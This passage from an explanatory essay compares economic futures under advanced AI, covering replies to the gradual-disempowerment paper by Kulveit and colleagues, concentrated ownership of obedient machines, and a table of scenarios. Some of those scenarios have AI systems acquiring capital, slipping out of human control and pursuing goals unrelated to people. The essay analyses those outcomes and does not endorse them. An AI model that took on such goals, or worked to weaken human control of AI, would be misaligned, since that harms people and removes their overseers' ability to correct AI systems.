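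The 40% figure depends on the risk staying constant. If the risk instead halved with each generation, as people's titles became better established, the total would never exceed about 1%. Hanson's ems also have a reason to protect retirees, because they have to retire to slower speeds themselves after a career that feels to them like perhaps a century. A rule against robbing retirees therefore protects their own future. An AI system that never expected to retire would not have this reason.

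Assadi's argument is strongest against a sudden seizure in a world with many machine owners of similar power, and weaker against gradual changes in taxes and laws, which could ruin people while leaving every machine owner's title secure.

### Machines that stay under human direction

In the most hopeful scenario, AI systems do what people ask, and people share what the machines produce. If output rose a hundredfold and governments shared out 5% of it equally, each person would get about five times today's average output per person, or roughly $70,000 a year.

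Making AI systems that reliably do what people want would be only the first step. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a 2025 reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the rest "Phase 2", in which humans have to keep effective control while AI systems surpass them by a growing margin at essentially everything. He doesn't rule out a good future that humans no longer control, but thinks it would be very hard to arrange and least likely if people lost control by accident.

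A more sceptical reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that if AI systems are aligned with their operators, it is hard to see how the leaders of governments and top AI companies could lose power. The likelier danger, it argues, is that these leaders end up with nearly all the power. It also argues that AI would probably corrupt human culture less than Kulveit and colleagues fear, because people exploited by AI would visibly do badly and others would copy those who were flourishing.

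If power did become concentrated in this way, human consumption could collapse even if every machine obeyed a human. Suppose 1,000 people owned all the machines, each consumed $1 billion a year, and nobody else got anything. Total human consumption would be $1 trillion a year, less than 2% of today's roughly $65 trillion, and almost everybody would starve. The owners could prevent this at very little cost to themselves, but having obedient machines wouldn't force them to.

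*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the original paper overestimates how well institutions serve people today. If voters and officials already struggle to notice and correct mistakes, they may also fail to notice that they are losing control. Preserving today's institutions might then not be enough to keep machines under human direction.

Shared abundance also needs limits on competition, such as a common tax or an agreement about how fast machines may expand, so that generous owners and countries don't fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

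The table lists rule by a few people and shared abundance separately because machines obey humans in both, so the two could be mistaken for one scenario. Where a scenario doesn't specify a detail, the entry gives the interpretation that best fits the rest of the scenario.

| Scenario | Who owns the machines | What the machines pursue | Competition | Total human consumption | Consumption share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
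| Relative disempowerment | People and states at first, AI systems increasingly | Goals that have less and less to do with people | Strong | Steady or rising | Shrinks towards zero |
| Absolute disempowerment | Firms, states or AI systems that people no longer influence | Growth, or goals unrelated to people | Strong | Falls, for many below subsistence | Close to zero |
| Production web | Companies whose boards have lost control | As much production as possible | Very strong | Rises, then falls to zero | Falls to zero |
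| Retired owners | Humans, for much of the capital | Income for ems and for human owners | Strong, but within the law | Rises quickly | Shrinks |
| Rule by a few people | A small group of humans | Whatever that group wants | Weak, unless rival groups remain | Rises or collapses, as the group chooses | Probably very low |
| Shared abundance | People in general, or states acting for them | Human welfare | Limited by law or agreement | Rises | People choose it |
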